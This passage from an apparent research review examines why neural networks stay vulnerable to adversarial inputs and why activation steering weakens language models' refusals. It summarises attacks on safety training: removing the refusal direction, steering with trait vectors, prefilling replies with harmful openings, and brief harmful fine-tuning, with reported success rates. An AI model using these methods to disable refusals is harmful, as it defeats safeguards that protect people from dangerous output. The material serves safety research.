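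The steeper slope may not mean that larger models are more sensitive either, because their trait vectors may be longer relative to the push needed to change a refusal. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, but the vector's push along the refusal direction is its length times that similarity. Model family also matters more than size in these results. Among the three 7B models, the slope ranges from −37 for Llama-2 to −125 for Qwen2.5, a larger difference than between Qwen 7B and Qwen 32B.

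### Studies that point the other way

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, found that steering became weaker as models grew. They built a refusal vector for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and measured how far it changed the models' choice between a refusal and a compliant answer in multiple-choice questions. They summarised the best result for each model in a formula:

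peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so nearly the whole decline happens between 7 and 13 billion. The formula has three adjustable constants and the study has three models, so the good fit says nothing about whether the curve would hold for a fourth. Multiple-choice answers are also a poor guide to what a model writes at length.

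Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional layers of a larger model drown out the vector. Alternatively, larger models may just need stronger steering. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) compared Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters over a range of steering strengths, and reported that the curves of effect against strength had almost the same shape, but the larger model's was stretched towards higher strengths. Steering reached the same peak effect in both models, and at high strengths it damaged the larger model's text less. If Llama-2 behaves the same way, a test at one fixed strength would make the larger models look more resistant than they are.

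Very small models may instead be hard to steer because they don't represent concepts clearly enough. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the number of steerable concepts in Pythia models rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, and the average effect of steering grew about 3.4 times. Both measures levelled off between 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Unclear representations could also explain why overlap with the refusal direction predicted almost nothing in Qwen 3B under one prompt attack, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

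Making a language model larger does little to protect it against removal of its refusal direction. When Arditi and colleagues tested this attack without a system prompt, it succeeded on most requests to the largest Llama-2 model and worked slightly better on the largest Qwen model than on the smallest. Fort's measure of attack resistance also did not rise steadily with size among Pythia models, although those tested had at most 2.8 billion parameters.

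Together, these studies suggest that steering becomes more effective as very small models get larger, but that beyond some size, models may need a stronger vector for the same effect. Anyone who runs the model can use a stronger vector, so size matters more for accidental damage, where a developer picks a strength for some harmless purpose, than for a deliberate attack.

### What is untested in frontier models

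The steering experiments on refusal used models much smaller than the largest current ones. Li and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, Ali and colleagues up to 70 billion, and Arditi and colleagues up to 72 billion. All of these models are open, and most were released in 2024 or earlier. Howe and colleagues tested prompt attacks on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

These experiments don't show whether a vector for a harmless trait would weaken refusals in a frontier model as much as it does in Qwen 14B. The trend in slopes isn't enough to answer this, because it comes from three sizes of one model family and the average changes don't follow it. A frontier model may also have had far more safety training, with unknown effects on how its refusals respond to steering. In a finished product, separate filters might catch the steered model's harmful replies.

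Only the developer of a closed model can run the full experiment on it. But Goodfire has already steered Kimi K2 Thinking, a very large open model, so outside researchers with enough hardware could measure how steering affects its refusals.

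## Why do these weaknesses persist?

Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which can operate at the same time. Ordinary training makes a network accurate on average but does not protect it against the most harmful small changes to images or activations. This explains why the weaknesses go uncorrected, but not why such small changes do damage or why one attack works on many networks. Other proposed causes include the number of inputs, patterns in the data, and features that overlap inside the network. A few concern only how developers train language models to refuse.

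### Training for the average case

A classifier can get nearly every test picture right even if an adversarial example lies close to each one, as long as such examples make up a tiny share of the pictures that actually occur (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*). In the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a picture with a score of 0.5 is about 29 standard deviations from an error if the signs of the pixel changes are random. Random signs would therefore almost never produce the error, but an attacker can find signs that do with a one-line calculation.

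If the training objective causes these weaknesses, changing it should reduce them, while further standard training should not help. The CIFAR-10 network WideResNet-28-10 fits both predictions, since it resists attacks only after adversarial training.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the training data also affects whether a network is wrong about inputs that its training ignores. They used an adversarially trained network to build a new training set. For each original picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same activations for both. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way resisted attacks fairly well. When they built the set from an ordinarily trained network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

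Later work has somewhat weakened this objection. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure and tested the resulting models with AutoAttack, which did not exist in 2019. They found only limited robustness.

### Many small effects, or more inputs than outputs

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to high dimensionality and linearity. A network adds up thousands of small contributions, and an attacker can make them all shift the output in the same direction. If so, even simple linear classifiers should be vulnerable, and their logistic regression model for distinguishing 3s from 7s was.

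Fort proposes a related explanation based on counting. A CIFAR-10 classifier divides a space of 3,072 dimensions among only ten classes, so regions for all ten can easily meet near a given picture. If there were more possible outputs than input dimensions, most of the regions would not need to be neighbours. In the simplest version of his theory, an attacker needs one bit of input to control each bit of output. Fort reports measuring about 16 to 25 bits for language models, so the estimate from counting alone is far too low.

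Both explanations make the effect of adversarial training hard to explain, because it changes a network's robustness without changing the number of its inputs or outputs. Fort himself expects it to change his ratio. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that linearity lets attackers use gradients, but something else must determine which directions are sensitive. The number of inputs therefore seems to limit how much an attacker could achieve, and training determines how much of that remains possible.

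### Patterns that people do not see

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the data. They call any function f that turns a picture into a number a feature. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero

where E is the average over pictures. It is robustly useful if it still points the right way after the worst allowed change:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

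Ordinary training rewards the first property and ignores the second. Take an invented classifier with two measurements. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only +0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it separates the classes better. On its own, the second measurement gives the right answer 97.7 per cent of the time and the first 84.1 per cent. The most accurate way to combine them weights each by its average divided by its variance:

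score = 1 · x₁ + 40 · x₂

A classifier that uses both measurements is right 98.7 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 can reverse the sign of the second measurement's average, which reduces accuracy to 7.6 per cent. A classifier that used only the first measurement would be right 78.8 per cent of the time under the same attack, but it would be 14.6 points less accurate without an attack. Robust image classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered images, as this explanation predicts.

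Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a training set to find out whether real photographs contain such brittle but useful patterns. They chose a target class for each picture, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network choose that class, and used the class as the picture's new label. For example, a picture of a dog with an invisible "cat" perturbation was labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels. For ImageNet, they used a restricted version with fewer, broader classes.

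| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Nearly every label in the two altered sets looks wrong to a person, and random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

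With random targets, the perturbations may also have made the visible content look slightly more like the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Goh, who found that this effect could account for a small amount of accuracy. The fixed rule excludes that explanation because it makes the visible content misleading. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will call the dogs in the test set cats. The network still got 43.7 per cent of the test set right.

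The same idea can explain why attacks transfer, since two networks trained on similar pictures would pick up similar brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

Ang Li and colleagues question whether these patterns are real features of the pictures. They trained networks on sets of pictures that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using supervised training and three methods that learn without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They scored each result as a share of what the same method achieved with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored at least 0.791 under every method, while the non-robust ones scored as low as 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in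 200 classes, the lowest scores were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for non-robust ones. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods.

They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. That limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't overturn the relabelling result, because a shortcut that works for supervised classifiers is enough to make them vulnerable. The test is also somewhat biased towards their conclusion, since they extracted the features from supervised networks.

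Brittle patterns can't be the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. Those examples didn't transfer between networks, so they seem to exploit quirks of a single network.

### Robust learning needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues asked how many examples a classifier needs before it can resist attack. In their main model, each example is a list of d numbers,

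x = y · θ + noise

where y is +1 or −1, θ is a fixed pattern of length √d, and the noise is independent for each number. One labelled example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy, even if the learner simply uses it as the weights, w = yx.

A hypothetical case shows how a classifier built from one training example can be accurate on ordinary inputs but fail under attack. Suppose the class mean θ has d = 10,000 entries, each +1 or −1, and the noise added to each entry has a standard deviation of 5. If the weights w are a single positive training example, the score w · x on new positive examples averages about 10,000, with a typical spread of about 2,550, so errors are very rare. An attacker who can change each input entry by up to ε = 0.25 can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, or about 10,170, which makes roughly half the answers wrong. The weights are mostly noise, which largely cancels out in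 the ordinary score, but the attacker can exploit the noise in every weight. Averaging four training examples halves this noise and reduces the attacker's effect to about 5,380, so the classifier is nearly always right even under attack.

If the noise grows with d at the rate that Schmidt and colleagues assume, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d. They also proved that no learning method can do much better. For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, apart from a logarithmic factor. Their proof uses one perturbation per class that would fool every classifier trained on too little data, which may be another reason why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers.

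Real data partly fit the theory. When Schmidt and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, it learned to classify the attacked training pictures almost perfectly. On test pictures it reached about 87 per cent without an attack and 47 per cent under attack, so its robustness did not generalise well to new pictures. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, enlarging the training set kept improving robust accuracy well after ordinary accuracy had levelled off. The later gains from synthetic pictures also fit the theory.

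The best objection comes from the same paper. In its second model of the data, every input value is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need far more data to become robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs no extra data, because rounding undoes an attacker's change from 1 to 0.7. MNIST digits are almost black and white, and adding such a rounding step made robust learning on MNIST much easier. High dimensions alone therefore don't create the need for extra data, which also depends on the images.

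Networks may lack the parameters for robustness as well as the data. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) state that robust networks need many parameters, because fitting the data with a function that doesn't change steeply takes more of them. The scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues level off near 90 per cent robust accuracy, which suggests that more data and larger networks would still leave some errors.

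### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition is the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one partly activates others. Stevinson and colleagues write the strength that a network reads for feature j as

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

where h is the activation vector, each a is a feature's true strength and each v its direction. The sum is interference. It usually stays small because most features are absent from any one picture, but an attacker can combine features in ways that natural pictures never do.

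Suppose a layer with two dimensions stores evidence for three classes, along

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.6, 0.8)

and the classifier picks the class with the strongest reading. A picture with evidence only for class 1 has a = (1, 0, 0) and gives the readings 1, 0 and 0.6, so the answer is correct. Now raise the evidence for class 2 to 0.6. The readings become

class 1: 1

class 2: 0.6

class 3: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.08

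The classifier answers "class 3", although the picture contains no evidence for class 3 at all, and class 1 still has the most evidence.

An attacker can do this with a smaller change by spreading it over all three features. A change of length 0.41 in the best direction, (−0.4, 0.8, 0.4), reaches the boundary, where a = (0.83, 0.33, 0.17). The largest part of the change goes to class 2, which is neither the true class nor the target. If each feature had its own dimension, making class 3 equal to class 1 would take a change of length 0.71, and the evidence for the two classes would then really be equal.

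The arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, every overlap would be −0.5 and each reading would be

1.5aⱼ − 0.5(a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

The second term is the same for all three classes, so the classifier always picks the class with the most evidence, and this kind of attack is impossible.

### Tests of superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, because a network can pack rare features more densely. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice the average interference of adversarially trained ones. Some networks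 with similar amounts of superposition differed in robustness, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to how the features were arranged.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which the correct class can be recomputed exactly after an attack. When there were fewer dimensions than classes, PGD found perturbations close to those predicted from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. It produced no adversarial examples in 1,000 attacks when there were as many dimensions as classes.

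Another experiment tested whether attacks on one network also worked on others trained separately. When the input features varied independently, the networks arranged them differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98 per cent when the features varied together in a fixed pattern and the networks arranged them in nearly the same way.

In real vision networks, researchers don't know the true features and can't set the amount of superposition directly. Sparse autoencoders should reconstruct activations less accurately when features are densely packed, so Gorton and Lewis used them on versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. In the network's last stage, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did.

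Gorton and Lewis say they know of no other reason why the robust networks' activations would be easier to rebuild, but the theory of Ilyas and colleagues suggests one. If adversarial training makes a network ignore brittle patterns, its activations contain less to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap.

In their experiments on real pictures, Stevinson and colleagues added a narrow layer just before the final scores of a vision transformer. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's actual effect on the uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

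The figure of 0.89 is less impressive than it looks. In two dimensions, a shift that favours the target over the true class must point within 90 degrees of the direction from the true class to the target, so the other classes' scores can differ only a little in how they change. The two-dimensional network also classified only 58.7 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent for the ten-dimensional version. The CIFAR-100 result is more informative because accuracy there fell only from 70.2 to 66.3 per cent.

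Networks can also develop overlap without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, the number of dimensions the network effectively used fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between the overlap of class directions and the attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79, so overlap explained little about the attacks at the lowest penalty. These tests cover only the last layer, and earlier layers may also store overlapping features.

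Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable, but that they haven't shown it to be necessary. It isn't necessary, because the classifier with two measurements has no overlapping features and an attack still lowers its accuracy to 7.6 per cent. How much superposition contributes to vulnerability in large image classifiers is unknown.

### Safety training that mostly changes the opening

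Language models have a further weakness because of how they learn to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, which had no safety training, and the models gave harmful answers to 68.6 and 85.4 per cent. When the researchers made the replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. Because the base models could already continue a refusal, safety training only had to teach them to start one.

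The safety-trained models differed from the base models mainly in their predictions for the first few tokens of a harmful answer. This could partly be because any model tends to continue the text it has been given, a caveat that also applies to the similar measurement by Xiong and colleagues for steering. The researchers got a more direct result by starting the reply with part of a harmful answer. As they made that part longer, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to more than 50 per cent.

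Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training would concentrate on the opening. If the model gives the next token of a sample refusal the probability p, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to that token's score is

p − 1

Before safety training, the first word of a refusal may have a probability of 0.01, which gives a slope of −0.99, so training raises its score strongly. After "I cannot fulfil", the next word may already have a probability of 0.99, so the slope is −0.01 and training changes almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for models that are nearly certain of the later tokens. But in the base models they measured, the probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5, which gives a slope of about half the maximum size, so the effect is probably weaker than in the theorem.

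Other features of training may add to the problem. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens affect more terms of the loss than later tokens do, because each token influences the loss at every position after it. Qi and colleagues note that people rarely write sample replies that start to help and then refuse. Training a model on ratings of its own replies leaves a similar gap, because once the model always opens with a refusal, it never gets a bad rating for continuing a harmful answer.

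Shallow refusals are a result of common training methods, and different training can make them deeper. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which improved its resistance to several attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference optimisation. Between positions 20 and 100 of the reply, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale.

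The phrase "a few tokens deep" also describes models' outputs better than their internal representations. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a linear probe could recognise harmful content far into a reply, and that the signal became clearer as the reply went on. The probe worked best on activations read at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The models apparently still represented the content as harmful but didn't act on that information. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise warns that findings from selected models don't show that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

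Shallow training helps explain why Cao and colleagues got harmful answers by steering only the start of a reply. It doesn't explain why one direction in the activations controls the start, or why steering towards unrelated traits affects it.

### Abilities that refusal training leaves in place

Steering can only bring out harmful knowledge that a model still has. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that safety training makes harmful output less likely without removing the ability to produce it. It cites studies of reasoning in which reinforcement learning changed how often models used existing skills but taught them no new ones. Applying this finding to safety is an inference, but fine-tuning experiments support it. After Qi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Such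 brief training is unlikely to have taught the model the content of those answers.

This explanation predicts that harmful abilities are much harder to train into a model that never learned them than to restore in one that did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes models with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers filtered dangerous material out of the initial training data. The models resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. By contrast, when researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr 7B after training, two examples recovered most of the lost accuracy.

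The same review notes that even after filtering, a model can get the missing information from outside tools, such as a search system. Filtering also can't easily prevent harm that requires no special knowledge, such as writing a defamatory article.

Steering can release a model's hidden abilities, but their existence does not explain why they are easy to release. In principle, a refusal that is very hard to switch off could protect a model's dangerous knowledge. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews the evidence that safety training is shallow and describes truly deep alignment as an open challenge.

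### Activations that no text produces

Ordinary training exposes a language model only to activations that text produces. In the 70-million-parameter model that Fort studied, the embedding layer can produce only 50,304 different vectors for a single token, out of the 2⁸¹⁹² that its number format allows. Context adds variety in later layers, but steering can still move activations to places that no text would reach, where the model has not been trained to behave safely.

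Stevinson and colleagues similarly expect adversarial perturbations that exploit superposition to fall outside the range of natural data, because natural images don't activate features in the combinations that these perturbations do.

If unfamiliar activations are the problem, training on displaced activations should help, and it did reduce harmful answers in Gu and colleagues' experiments. But this training also teaches the model to refuse under more conditions in general, so the improvement doesn't prove that explanation.

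Some steering works while keeping activations within their usual range, at least along the steered direction. Marshall and colleagues set the refusal component to its average for harmless prompts, a value common in ordinary use. Unfamiliar activations are therefore a better explanation for the effects of long random vectors than for those of a carefully chosen refusal direction, which may make the model process a harmful request as it would a harmless one.

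### Which explanations cover both images and steering?

| Explanation | Images | Steering | Expected effect of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for the average case | Yes | Yes | No reliable gain without training against attacks |
| High dimensions | Yes | Partly | No gain, since wider layers give attackers more to control |
| Patterns that people do not see | Yes | Not tested | No gain while the patterns still predict the label |
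| Too little data | Yes | Not tested | Slow gains from robust training on more data |
| Overlapping features | Yes, in small networks | Plausible | Depends on how many features share each dimension |
| Shallow safety training | No | Partly | No gain unless the training method changes |
| Abilities left in place | No | Yes | More harmful knowledge for an attacker to release |
| Unfamiliar activations | By analogy | Partly | No gain from more text alone |

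Training for the average case is the broadest explanation for these weaknesses, although it is the least informative about any particular attack. It means the network wasn't trained to handle a certain change, but it doesn't predict which changes will work. The high dimension of the input explains image attacks better than steering, because an image attacker has to combine thousands of tiny changes, while someone who steers a model can add one very large vector.

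Superposition is the only explanation in the table that offers a specific mechanism for both weaknesses. In the example with three features, adding a steering vector along v₂ would raise the reading for feature 3 by 0.8 for every unit of v₂, even if the person steering didn't intend it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) similarly argues that, in language models, even a vector for an unrelated task can overlap with directions that matter for safety. Li and Kasneci's repaired vectors suggest that developers can avoid much of this interference for a given vector, even if the model's features overlap.

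The evidence from steering is mixed. Overlap with the refusal direction seems to explain only part of the effect of the trait vectors that Li and colleagues tested, and very little of the damage from Korznikov and colleagues' features. Those vectors might interfere with other features that matter for refusal, but researchers can't test this without knowing which features those are.

Only the data explanation predicts that robustness improves steadily with scale, and only for networks trained to resist attacks. This matches the slow gains of adversarially trained image classifiers. The superposition explanation could predict either improvement or decline, because a wider network has more room to keep features apart but may also learn more of them. Neither of the two superposition studies measured how this balance changes as networks grow.
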